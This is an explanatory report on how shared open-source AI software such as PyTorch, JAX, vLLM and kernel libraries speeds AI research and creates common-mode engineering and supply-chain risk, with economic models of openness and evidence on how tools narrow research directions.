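# Shared open codebases in AI research: effects on speed of deployment and on engineering risk

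## What is a shared open codebase, and which parts of AI research depend on one?

A shared open codebase is software that many organisations use and any of them may change, because its owners published it under an open-source licence. The best-known example in AI research is PyTorch, a library in which researchers define and train neural networks. University groups, start-ups and the largest AI companies build on it and on a few dozen related programs, which spread training over many chips, store the finished models and run them for users. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed 23 practitioners about such tools in 2022, and all of them called the tools crucial to their work. The two researchers knew of no earlier detailed study of how this software shapes AI development, although others had written a good deal about computing power, data and algorithms.

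A codebase's licence is the legal text that sets out what others may do with the code. PyTorch's, a version of the BSD licence, lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, even inside a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The main version of a project is called its upstream, and its maintainers decide which changes to accept. Anyone who dislikes their decisions can develop a separate copy, called a fork, but must then carry over later upstream improvements by hand. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the maintainers of vLLM, a program that runs trained models, deleted the older of its two execution engines, some 37,000 lines of code. Users who relied on that engine have to adapt, stay on an old release or keep a fork.

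A dependency is a program that another program needs in order to work, and it can have dependencies of its own. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies of a typical AI system that combines 48 open-source projects. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing both direct and indirect dependencies leads to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, and no user can have read more than a small fraction of that code.

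### The layers under one small model

Suppose three people at a university have an idea for a new kind of attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the earlier words of a text when predicting the next one. They want to train a model with 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and put it online for others to try.

They start in a framework. Training repeats one small step many times. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts with parameters θ. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇L(θ) contains the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. This model needs 100 million derivatives per step. The group could estimate them by nudging one parameter at a time, which would take 100 million runs of the model, or could work out the formulas on paper and redo them after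 every change to the design.

A framework does this work by automatic differentiation. PyTorch records the operations each time the program runs (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, *PyTorch*, 2019). It then goes backwards through the record and combines the known derivatives of the individual operations by the chain rule, so one backward pass yields the whole gradient. If the new attention step includes an operation that PyTorch lacks, the group writes one function for the operation and another for its derivative, and the framework uses them when it computes the gradient.

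Each operation in the framework relies on a kernel, a small program that carries out that operation efficiently on a particular chip. Without shared kernels, the group would have to write low-level code for every operation, deciding how to split the numbers into blocks that suit the chip's memory, and start again for another make of chip. Paszke and colleagues credit much of the early supply of kernels to cuDNN, a library from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the world's AI computing. Nvidia gives cuDNN away but keeps most of the source code closed, so the open stack depends partly on software that outsiders cannot change.

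An unusual attention step may have no ready-made kernel. To shorten the work of writing one, Helion, a kernel-writing language from Meta, lets the programmer describe the operation in Python and then searches hundreds of candidate implementations for a fast one, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), the non-profit that hosts the project. Frameworks also handle low-level chores such as managing GPU memory. Nvidia's routine for freeing that memory can hold up a program until every GPU has finished its queued work, so PyTorch keeps its own stock of memory and reuses it. Paszke and colleagues remark that most users do not know about this part of the design.

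The model would fit on one GPU, but the group wants results sooner and borrows sixteen. Each GPU processes different examples and computes its own gradient. A communication library such as Nvidia's NCCL then combines the gradients so that all sixteen copies of the model stay identical. Distributed-training software such as TorchTitan, DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM coordinates this process and also splits larger models across GPUs. A long run also needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of its state, so that it can restart after a hardware failure.

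Restarting a training run correctly is difficult. PyTorch (2026) describes a test of Zephon, a data-loading tool, on a billion-parameter model. The testers saved a run on 16 GPUs, resumed it on 8, 32 and 64, and confirmed that the model received exactly the same batches of data each time. A home-made script that got this wrong could skip or repeat training data without producing an error message.

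To test whether the new attention mechanism beats the old one, the group needs existing models for comparison. Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, contains working versions of many published designs, which the group would otherwise have to rebuild from the papers. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) searched public code for the lines that load such libraries and found Transformers far ahead of the next four. The search looked specifically for signs of Hugging Face libraries, so it doesn't show how many projects do without them. To score the models, the group can use lm-eval-harness, a test suite from the research collective EleutherAI. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count the suite among the de facto industry standards.

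The trained parameters are then saved to a file. For years the usual format was pickle, Python's general method for saving objects, but loading a pickle file can execute whatever code its author put there. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the discovery in February 2024 of roughly one hundred models containing such malicious code on Hugging Face's public hub. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the parameters with a table of contents and prevents such code from running, as the PyTorch Foundation (2026) explained when it took over the project from Hugging Face. A group with no shared format would have to invent one and persuade other developers to support it in their software.

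Users reach the model through an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which answers many people's requests at once on the same chips. Building an engine requires writing a scheduler, a memory manager and another set of kernels, for a purpose unrelated to the group's idea. The three researchers may have written only a small part of the software between their idea and the user: the attention step, a configuration file and some scripts.

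### Code, weights, data and papers

When a company releases an "open" AI model, it usually publishes the weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, but keeps the training data and many of the decisions behind the model private. Outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot reproduce it. The press often mislabels such models as open source. Tan and colleagues compare weights to a finished artifact, whereas access to source code once meant access to the complete blueprint. Cesarano and Monperrus add that an engineer can work out what a training script does by reading it, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters, which matters for finding faults.

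Open data is also distinct from open code. The Pile, EleutherAI's collection of text for training language models, is a dataset that others can reuse with whatever code they like. A published paper describes a method and may come with no code. An organisation can share any of its code, weights, data or papers and withhold the rest. For example, a company that publishes neither weights nor data may still train its models in PyTorch and contribute improvements to it.

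The resources needed to contribute also differ. Tan and colleagues point out that contributors to ordinary open-source software can usually work on commodity hardware, but most of them lack the capital and computing power to develop a large model. Some shared AI code, such as TorchTitan, falls in between. Anyone can read it, but testing a change to it at full scale requires a cluster.

### From many frameworks to two

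In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained that researchers had developed powerful algorithms but did not openly share their implementations. The available software was hard to use, and programs from different groups worked poorly together. The sixteen signatories, including Yann LeCun and Léon Bottou, blamed weak incentives. They asked for a collection of peer-reviewed software with short accompanying articles, so that writing a good program would count as a publication.

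Frameworks multiplied over the following decade. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) traces their development from Torch (2002), which used the uncommon language Lua, through Theano (2010), which pioneered efficient automatic differentiation, to Caffe, which was popular for computer vision. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell write that by 2016 several frameworks, including MXNet, Theano, TensorFlow and Torch, had large shares of the field. A model written in one framework had to be rewritten to run in another.

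The main technical disagreement was over when to run the computation. In Theano and Google's early TensorFlow, the user described the whole calculation as a fixed graph before running it. The software could optimise the entire graph in advance, but the user could not simply print an intermediate value to find an error. PyTorch, which came out of Facebook (now Meta) in 2016, ran each line immediately, like any other Python program. An earlier framework, Chainer, had done the same, but this made it slower. As a rule of thumb, PyTorch's developers were willing to give up 10 per cent of speed for a much simpler tool, but not 100 per cent.

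Researchers preferred PyTorch, the simpler tool. Paszke and colleagues found it in 296 submissions to ICLR 2019, a leading machine learning conference, and TensorFlow 2 adopted the same immediate style of execution. In June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62 per cent of public implementations of papers, TensorFlow for 7 per cent and JAX for 1 per cent. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell took these figures from the website Papers with Code. JAX is a Google framework from 2018 that adds automatic differentiation and support for AI chips to NumPy, Python's standard library for arrays. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought the JAX figure understated its growing use, since Google's laboratory DeepMind had publicly adopted it. The figures also exclude companies' private code.

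The figure quoted for frontier companies comes from Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, who said in a 2026 interview, Tech.eu's *Pytorch*, that more than 90 per cent of laboratories developing frontier models use PyTorch. Collier has an interest in promoting PyTorch, and he did not say which laboratories he counted or how much of their work uses it. In *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*, Google's Iyer and Kilaru (2025) name Anthropic, xAI and Apple as companies that build their models with JAX as one of their tools. Google also has an interest, since JAX helps it sell computing time on its AI chips, the TPUs. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory can use both frameworks.

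The gap between the two camps has narrowed since then. Until October 2026, vLLM and SGLang needed JAX to run on TPUs. New versions run on TPUs directly from PyTorch, and Meta already uses one of them in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon released a similar PyTorch connection for its Trainium chips the same week.

At least one large developer is moving away from shared code. Elon Musk announced in May 2026 that SpaceX had nearly finished its own training software, written mostly in the low-level language C, for a cluster of 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026). This is Musk's own account of unfinished software. If it is accurate, it suggests that an organisation with enough chips can find it worthwhile to write its own version of software that nearly everyone else shares.

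### Two forms of engineering risk

Engineering risk is the chance that a project fails, runs late or gives wrong results because of how people built or ran its software. For example, a mistake in the three researchers' data loader could feed the model the same texts over and over, making a good idea look bad. Engineering risk does not include the chance that the idea itself is wrong, such as their new attention mechanism being no better than the old one.

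A project can fail in this way on its own, through a bug in code that nobody else runs. It can also fail in a common-mode failure, when one fault hits many projects at once because they all depend on the same part. A hypothetical example shows why the two need separate treatment. If 100 groups each write a data loader, and each loader has a 5 per cent chance of a serious bug, five groups on average get wrong results. If all 100 instead use one shared loader with a 1 per cent chance of such a bug, the expected number of failures falls to one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody fails and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. If everybody fails, the groups' results might well agree with one another, so no discrepancy would alert them to the bug.

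*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of security: reuse saves developers from starting from scratch, but a vulnerability in one component can spread to every project that depends on it. Early in 2026, attackers exploited this in LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call many different language models. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the attackers used a compromised dependency to get into the automated system that builds LiteLLM's releases, then published a version that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. Faults can also spread this way without an attacker. For example, Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a GPU driver update that changes how a chip does arithmetic can alter the course of training runs and the answers of deployed models at the same time.

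## Why would sharing code speed up AI development, and why might it slow it down?

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Software is non-rival because a thousand laboratories can run the same data loader at once, and another copy costs almost nothing. If each laboratory writes its own, most of that work repeats what somebody has already done. Avoiding this duplication is the main economic reason to expect shared code to speed up research. It might not, mainly because a developer who gives code away may never recover the cost of writing it.

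### When sharing saves work

A hypothetical example shows how much work sharing can save. Suppose twenty teams each need a program that restarts interrupted training runs. If writing one for a single team takes 10 engineer-years (an engineer-year is one engineer's work for a year), twenty separate programs take 200. A shared version takes longer to write, say 15 engineer-years, because it has to work on other teams' hardware and needs proper documentation. If each team then spends 1 engineer-year learning it and fitting it to its own system, the total is 15 + 20 × 1 = 35 engineer-years, which saves 165.

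The saving shrinks as the tool becomes harder to adopt:

| Adoption cost per team (engineer-years) | Total cost with sharing | Saving against 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 165 |
| 5 | 115 | 85 |
| 9 | 195 | 5 |
| 9.25 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | 215 | −15 |

Suppose that n teams would each need c units of work to build their own tool, that a shared version takes S units to write, and that each team needs a units to adopt it. Sharing saves work if S + na < nc, or a < c − S/n. If c = 10 and S = 15, the limit on a is 9.25 with twenty teams but only 2.5 with two, so a tool that few teams need has to be very easy to adopt. A team can easily exceed the limit if it has unusual hardware or must keep adapting to upstream changes.

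If AI coding tools cut all the work by 80 per cent, building separate tools takes 40 engineer-years and sharing takes 7, so sharing saves the same proportion as before. But if they cut only the work of writing code, and adoption still takes each team a full engineer-year, separate tools take 40 engineer-years and sharing takes 23. Sharing stops saving work once a team can write its own tool in about 1.1 engineer-years.

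Sharing code can also save engineer-years without making a project finish sooner, for example if the project is waiting for chips.

The savings are also uneven. If one of the twenty teams writes the shared tool, it spends 16 engineer-years, including the time it takes to adopt the tool, when it could have spent 10. It loses 6 engineer-years, while each of the other nineteen teams saves 9. Unless the team gets something else in return, it has no selfish reason to do the work.

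### Who decides to be open

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considered the effects of openness on AI research as a whole, including the publication of algorithms and scientific ideas as well as source code. In the short term, he expected openness to spread existing techniques faster, because more people could use them at little cost. He thought the effect would be small, since so much was already public. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and all four had released platform code.

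Bostrom was less sure about the medium term, meaning the time it takes for new research to reach practical use. Over that period, openness can change how much firms invest. He drew on Kenneth Arrow's point that a firm without some market power cannot capture the value of its own ideas, because others can use them too. He also drew on Joseph Schumpeter, whose work suggested that monopoly profits make existing products more expensive than necessary, but that the prospect of earning those profits encourages firms to develop new products.

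Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million developing a faster way to train models. The method would save it $4 million a year until rivals had it too, when competition would force the laboratory to pass the saving on to customers. If it could keep the method secret for three years, it would save $12 million and the investment would be worthwhile. If it had to publish at once, it would not invest, so there would be no method to share.

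In Bostrom's view, how much this matters depends on who decides to be open. A general rule, such as a change in patent law or a strong professional norm, would lower the profits every developer can expect from new ideas, and investment might fall across the field. But developers would no longer have to negotiate their way through overlapping patents, and researchers at different organisations could talk freely and avoid repeating one another's work. Bostrom concluded that such a rule could speed progress up or slow it down, depending on the kind of openness. Firms would also adapt to such a rule. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), developers choose how open to be, and some offer partly open models that fall short of the legal definition of open source.

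A single developer's decision to be open has much less effect on other firms' incentives, since they can still keep their own secrets. For this case Bostrom assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the forgone money on something with no effect on technology. He then thought it plausible that openness speeds progress, especially in theory and in process innovations, meaning better ways of making things as opposed to new products to sell. Training frameworks and inference engines are process innovations for most of the organisations that use them. No rule forced Facebook to release PyTorch or Google to release TensorFlow, so they belong to Bostrom's more favourable case. (His better-known worry, that openness tightens the race to build advanced AI, is about safety.)

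### Can free code crowd out paid research?

Bostrom noted one theoretical exception, in which even voluntary generosity slows progress. It comes from *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002), which models an economy that grows by inventing new products. Profit-seeking firms invent some of these products and sell them above cost. "Philanthropists" invent others, which anyone may produce and which therefore sell at cost. The philanthropists take no workers from the rest of the economy, and every new product makes the next invention cheaper, so growth rises at first, as soon as they start work.

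The harm comes later, as customers shift their spending towards free products. Buyers in the model take μ^(μ/(μ−1)) times as much of a free product as of a paid one, where μ is the paid product's price divided by its cost. With a mark-up of 43 per cent (μ = 1.43), that is about 3.3 times as much. The shift lowers profits on paid products, so firms do less research. In the long run, the economy can lose more paid inventions than it gains free ones.

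For free invention to raise long-run growth, the mark-up must at least satisfy

μ + μ^(−μ/(μ−1)) > 2.

The left side is 1.80 at a mark-up of 50 per cent and 2.07 at 80 per cent. Saint-Paul concluded that free invention lowers growth at any mark-up below about 70 per cent, which he considered the reasonable range. In his numerical example, the economy grows by 1 per cent a year without philanthropists. By his formula, one philanthropist per hundred workers would cut growth to about 0.6 per cent.

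The crowding-out argument fits AI infrastructure badly. The economic model behind it assumes that free and paid products compete for the same customers' money, whereas PyTorch makes a chatbot cheaper to build and doesn't compete with its subscriptions. The argument applies better to firms that sell programming tools. A start-up with a paid training framework has to compete with several free ones, so investors may reasonably decline to fund it.

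The philanthropists are also unlike many of the people who write open-source code. Kiema (2005), in *Open Source Products as Nonproprietary Innovations in Endogenous Growth Theory*, objected that many of these people are students or IT industry employees, and tried a different model in which new products replace old ones. In this model, free code from outside philanthropists still reduced growth. But when the research sector's own employees wrote it in their spare time, and enjoyed doing so, it raised growth for plausible parameter values, provided that research did not depend too heavily on capital. That condition may not hold for AI research, which now depends on very expensive chips. Much of today's shared AI code also isn't written as a hobby, since companies pay many of the people who write it.

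### What a developer gets back

The team in the first example has to recover 6 engineer-years of work. One way is to sell what economists call a complementary product, which becomes more valuable as the code spreads. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away a program and charges for support. *Towards understanding open and coopetitive platform ecosystems* (Teixeira, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) follows the history of TensorFlow and argues that a company can gain despite giving up its intellectual property, because a larger market increases demand for its other products and services. Google, for example, rents out chips that run TensorFlow.

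A firm can also benefit when outsiders build on its designs. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes one company's reasoning that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that once others build on the company's stack, the company can more easily bring their innovations into its own products.

Openness also helps laboratories hire. Researchers like to work where they can publish, because publications and public code show future employers what they can do. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their abilities. A laboratory that competes for them has a reason to be open even if it has no interest in benefiting the public.

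Some reasons to invest in research do not depend on secrecy. A firm needs its own researchers to understand and use other people's discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Copying also takes time, so whoever has an idea first has a head start even after publishing it. In the $10 million example, the laboratory breaks even when rivals need two and a half years to catch up.

In AI, rivals may need much less time to catch up. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models matched the benchmark scores of leading closed models within three to six months. Six months of exclusive use would earn the laboratory only $2 million. The comparison is rough, since a rival can match a score without copying the method behind it, but it suggests that a head start alone will not pay for expensive research.

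Finally, competitors may find it worthwhile to jointly build an input they all use. *Open Source Without Free-Riding* argues that contributing to such an input gives a firm no edge, because it helps competitors just as much. But it helps the industry as a whole, and so the average firm in it. If better training software makes AI products cheaper and more people buy them, every seller can gain.

These rewards may not last. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents choose and assemble open-source packages for their users. The agents make packages easier to use and new software easier to write. But a user who leaves the work to an agent doesn't read the documentation, report bugs or notice who wrote the code, and many maintainers earn their living from that attention. In the model, developers put effort into writing a package before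 they know how good it will be, then release it only if the expected reward justifies the further effort of sharing it. When attention falls faster than the effort required, fewer people write packages and fewer release them, which leaves users worse off even though their tools are better.

The main real-world case in the paper is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent. Koren and colleagues also found that if only professional developers use the agents, and ordinary users still deal with the software directly, more packages appear in their model and average quality rises. The danger is greatest for small projects that depend on attention. A chip maker that pays engineers to improve PyTorch profits from selling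 chips, whether or not anyone visits the project's website.

### Infrastructure and distinctive methods

The case for sharing is strongest for infrastructure, such as frameworks, file formats and communication libraries. Every laboratory needs these, and few customers notice them. Duplicating them is expensive, and a laboratory loses little when a rival uses the same ones.

The Schumpeter and Arrow argument applies more strongly to the methods that set one laboratory's models apart from another's. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* identifies the complex environments in which laboratories train AI agents, and the prompts that place the agents in them, as what now matters most to anyone trying to copy a leading model. Both are much easier to hide than a model's answers. Requiring laboratories to publish them would spread current techniques quickly, but could also weaken the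 incentive to develop new ones.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that companies are less likely to open-source a language model the further it outperforms its rivals. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed one possible reason, which is that openness makes a model cheaper for customers to adapt but can also make competing models easier to use.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that the immediate benefits of opening a model cover less than half of the immediate costs. They inferred that companies expect to gain later, when outside developers' work with one model helps improve the next. They also pointed out that users of ordinary open-source software, unlike users of open models, can improve the code directly. A framework's next release can include an outsider's bug fix, but a company has to train a new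 model to benefit from what outsiders learned about the old one. Estimates for models may therefore understate what a firm gets back from sharing code.

The line between infrastructure and distinctive methods also depends on what a firm sells. Nagle and Yue note that many companies run open models for paying customers with software built on vLLM, the shared inference engine. Their competitors can use vLLM too, so these companies have to compete through the improvements they add, such as faster kernels. A chip maker benefits from giving away a faster kernel because it makes the chips more attractive, but the same kernel may be the main thing that distinguishes an inference company from its competitors.

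### What economists have measured

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open-source software has a price of zero, and nobody knows the quantity because anyone may copy it. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* gives this as a reason people often describe open-source work as altruism. Koren and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the social value of open-source software is large compared with the cost of producing it. This finding supports the general case for non-rival goods, but it doesn't show how much sharing code has sped up AI development.

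Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed AI models to open ones. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models and handled just under 1 per cent of the market. Closed models processed 80 per cent of the text there, at an average of six times the price of open ones. Wherever customers used a closed model that was both more expensive and weaker on benchmarks than an open one, Nagle and Yue calculated what switching would have saved. The total for OpenRouter was between $104 million and $146 million, which they scaled up to the whole market. Their estimates for the whole market ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, depending on how they estimated its size.

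The estimate accounts only for price and benchmark scores, although customers may have had other good reasons to stay, such as trust in a supplier or the cost of switching. It also leaves out what other developers learn from open models. Usage has changed since then. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a later count in which open models produced 69.1 per cent of the text on OpenRouter.

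There is less evidence on whether open AI speeds up research than on whether it saves customers money. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* lists as a question for future studies whether open AI leads to more start-ups, more patents or more efficient research. Habibi found that research activity increased after a company opened an advanced language model, but this was the effect of releasing a model, not a codebase.

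In *Engineering value*, the closest study of shared AI code itself, Rock (2022) used Google's release of TensorFlow as a natural experiment. The release made deep learning much easier to learn, so AI skills became less scarce. Rock used more than 180 million LinkedIn job records to identify companies that already employed people with those skills. Companies with more of these employees gained 4 to 7 per cent in market value after the release. If free code had mainly destroyed the value of private investment in AI, their share prices should have fallen. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which can rise without any research finishing sooner.

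## How does common software change what researchers do?

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) draws on the 23 interviews mentioned earlier, with people who use free frameworks. The interviews were part of Langenkamp's master's research at MIT. They were qualitative, so they provide people's accounts of their work, not measurements of it. In a thesis of the same title, Langenkamp (2022) used the interviews to build a causal model of how releasing code creates economic value. In this model, common tools standardise the field, make experiments easier and create communities.

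### What the practitioners described

All 23 interviewees used PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow, which reflects how standardised research tools had become. The kinds of model people work on also converged. According to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, working with a network of one million parameters took serious engineering around 2012. By 2022, anyone with the right hardware could download one with more than 170 billion. Shared tools and better chips thus increased the share of research that involved large neural networks.

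Frameworks automated gradient computation early because its many steps hardly differ from one model to the next. Preparing a dataset takes fewer steps, but they differ with every dataset, and in 2022 no single tool had become standard.

The second effect is easier experimentation, partly because common software saves researchers time on chores. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on to PyTorch, summarises the weights in each part of a model, which can spare a researcher hours of debugging.

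Communities matter because they turn users into contributors. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell heard several stories of users who became major contributors to a project and then got a job at the organisation behind it. Soumith Chintala, who co-created PyTorch, has said that its users shaped his early work on it. Sylvain Gugger, who had taught mathematics at a French university, followed a similar path. He told the podcast Signals and Threads that in 2017 he took an online course from fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, and began to join in the discussions. He later helped to write fast.ai's library and to maintain Hugging Face's Transformers.

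### An architecture that fixed graphs made awkward

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that a framework can change which ideas occur to people. Their example is the Tree-LSTM, a network that processes a sentence according to its grammatical structure instead of from left to right.

The phrase "small car factory" shows why this is hard to program. It can mean a factory for small cars, in which case the network should combine "small" with "car" and then combine the result with "factory". It can also mean a small factory for cars, and then "car" and "factory" go together first. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each word be a single number (x₁, x₂ and x₃), and let the network combine two items a and b into w(a + b), where w is the parameter it has to learn. The two readings give different outputs h, with different derivatives:

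| Reading | Output h | Derivative dh/dw | Value at w = 2, x = (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (small car) factory | w(w(x₁ + x₂) + x₃) | 2w(x₁ + x₂) + x₃ | 15 |
| small (car factory) | w(x₁ + w(x₂ + x₃)) | x₁ + 2w(x₂ + x₃) | 21 |

A ten-word sentence has 4,862 possible trees of this kind, and a real Tree-LSTM's combining rule is much more complicated, so nobody would want to work out these derivatives by hand.

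To process a sentence as a tree of phrases in PyTorch, the researcher writes one function that calls itself. The function returns the numbers that represent a word if it is given a single word, and otherwise processes the two halves of the phrase and combines the results. Python runs the function on whatever tree it is given, PyTorch records the operations that ran, and the backward pass computes the correct derivative for that sentence. With a fixed graph, the researcher had to either build a new graph for each sentence or describe in advance a calculation that covered every possible tree, using the framework's own substitutes for Python's loops and branches.

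Researchers were already training networks on tree-shaped data in the 1990s, with code they wrote themselves, so Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell overstate the case when they call such architectures "previously unimaginable" in graph-based frameworks. Paszke and colleagues offer a second example, generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake data and another tries to detect it. A rigid interface would handle these networks badly because each model's loss depends on both models, while in PyTorch the training procedure takes only about fifteen lines. But Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues had invented these networks in 2014 using Theano, a fixed-graph framework. PyTorch's more modest benefit was to make such ideas much easier to try and to vary.

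### How much faster?

People can reliably say why they left TensorFlow or that a tool saved them an afternoon of debugging, but not how much sooner their field reached a result because of the tool. Every interviewee used a shared framework, so the study had no non-users for comparison, and nobody has observed the same field without such frameworks. Computing power and budgets also grew enormously while the frameworks spread, and interviewees can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the frameworks.

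In his thesis, Langenkamp compared the cost of contributions on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with the economic gains. He estimated that the average dollar invested in open machine learning software creates at least $100 of value, or about $30 billion in 2022. The estimate does not measure how much research time the software saved. Timing one shared program after each change gives a more reliable measure of speed, but only for that program.

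### When tools favour the ideas they already support

Good tools make some experiments easier to run, so experiments without such tools become harder by comparison. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compared PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search, which draws on tens of thousands of posts. FastDownward users had to unpack and configure the program by hand. When the two researchers searched the web for FastDownward errors, they found no answer for most of them and had to turn to the project's own forum. They attribute the difference to PyTorch's team of full-time engineers.

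They believe that such friction affects which problems researchers choose, and that the effect reinforces itself. Easy-to-use tools lead companies to adopt deep learning, the companies advertise jobs, and more people learn the tools and improve them. They searched the job site Indeed and found more than 15,000 advertisements mentioning deep learning, 40 mentioning probabilistic programming and 8 mentioning automated planning.

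Demand on this scale could equally have arisen because deep learning worked better than other approaches, and the order of events suggests that it did at first. Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, four years before PyTorch, and Alex Krizhevsky wrote the GPU code for it himself. PyTorch may have widened a lead that deep learning already had.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces the problem further back, to the chips. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which the general-purpose processors of the time did badly. The dominant AI languages, LISP and Prolog,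 suited logical rules, so neural network researchers mostly had to write low-level code. In the 2000s, researchers began trying GPUs, designed for graphics and video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This history shows that unsuitable tools can delay a good idea by decades. It can't show how often they prevent one from ever succeeding, because an idea that never had suitable hardware may never have been recognised as good. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but she expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that already had paying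 customers. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) describes the danger as premature lock-in, in which a field settles on one technology too early.

A field may also be narrow for reasons other than its tools. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) asks why developers concentrate on building one very capable model instead of groups of models that work together. It points to benchmarks that score models one at a time and to the success of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Neither cause depends on which framework people use, so better software for other approaches would not remove either.

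### Stuck in a rut?

Google researchers Barham and Isard argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that engineers were doing an excellent job of speeding up five-year-old benchmarks but gradually making new ideas harder to explore. They had run into this problem while working on capsule networks, a computer vision design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. The networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because engineers had written fast kernels only for the operations that popular models use.

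Barham and Isard found two unsatisfactory ways around this. They could build the capsule operation out of operations that PyTorch or TensorFlow already had, which worked best but moved about a hundred times more data than necessary. Or they could ask a compiler to generate a new kernel. In their test on an ordinary image-processing operation, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. A compiler beat hand-written code in one case, after about 17 minutes, but a whole model may need many kernels.

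They also said that programmers would make fewer mistakes if they could refer to the dimensions of their data by name, such as "height" or "colour", instead of by position. But existing kernels expect the dimensions in a fixed order, which makes the feature difficult to add. And as long as no popular framework offers it, kernel developers have little reason to support it.

Speed tests by Paszke and colleagues fit this account. They trained six standard models and found PyTorch's speed within 17 per cent of the fastest framework's on each. They attributed this to the frameworks using the same Nvidia libraries for most of the computation. A researcher who moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch therefore no longer had to use a fixed graph, but still depended on the same kernels.

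By 2018, researchers could work around some limits of common frameworks, but speeding up a single architecture was a research project in itself. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used a kernel generator from Facebook to make capsule networks train 2.2 times faster, and believed theirs was the fastest version in PyTorch. *Convolutional Neural Networks in APL* argues that users have to understand a framework's enormous codebase to go much beyond its built-in functions, which leaves experts in other fields dependent on framework specialists.

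### Cheaper kernels

As remedies, Hooker proposed specialised languages in which programmers describe what they want and leave the details to a compiler, and automatic tuning of the program for each chip. Later tools have taken this approach. In Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, the programmer writes Python-like code for whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler decides how to divide each block among the chip's many small processing units.

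FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers introduced in 2024, is narrower and easier to use. It would help the three researchers from the earlier example, who wanted to try a new kind of attention. Ordinary attention gives each earlier word j a score sᵢⱼ for its relevance to the current word i. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one,

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

and uses them to average the information from the earlier words. With FlexAttention, the researchers can replace sᵢⱼ by a formula of their own, such as sᵢⱼ − 0.1(i − j), which favours nearby words. Of two words with the same original score, one that is 20 places further back then gets about a seventh of the weight.

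In plain PyTorch, this change would normally require storing a table of every score, which has 268 million entries for a text of 16,384 words. FlexAttention generates a kernel that works through the table in blocks and never stores all of it. The researchers write one line of mathematics and no GPU code. But if their idea eliminates the weights, they need a more general tool than FlexAttention.

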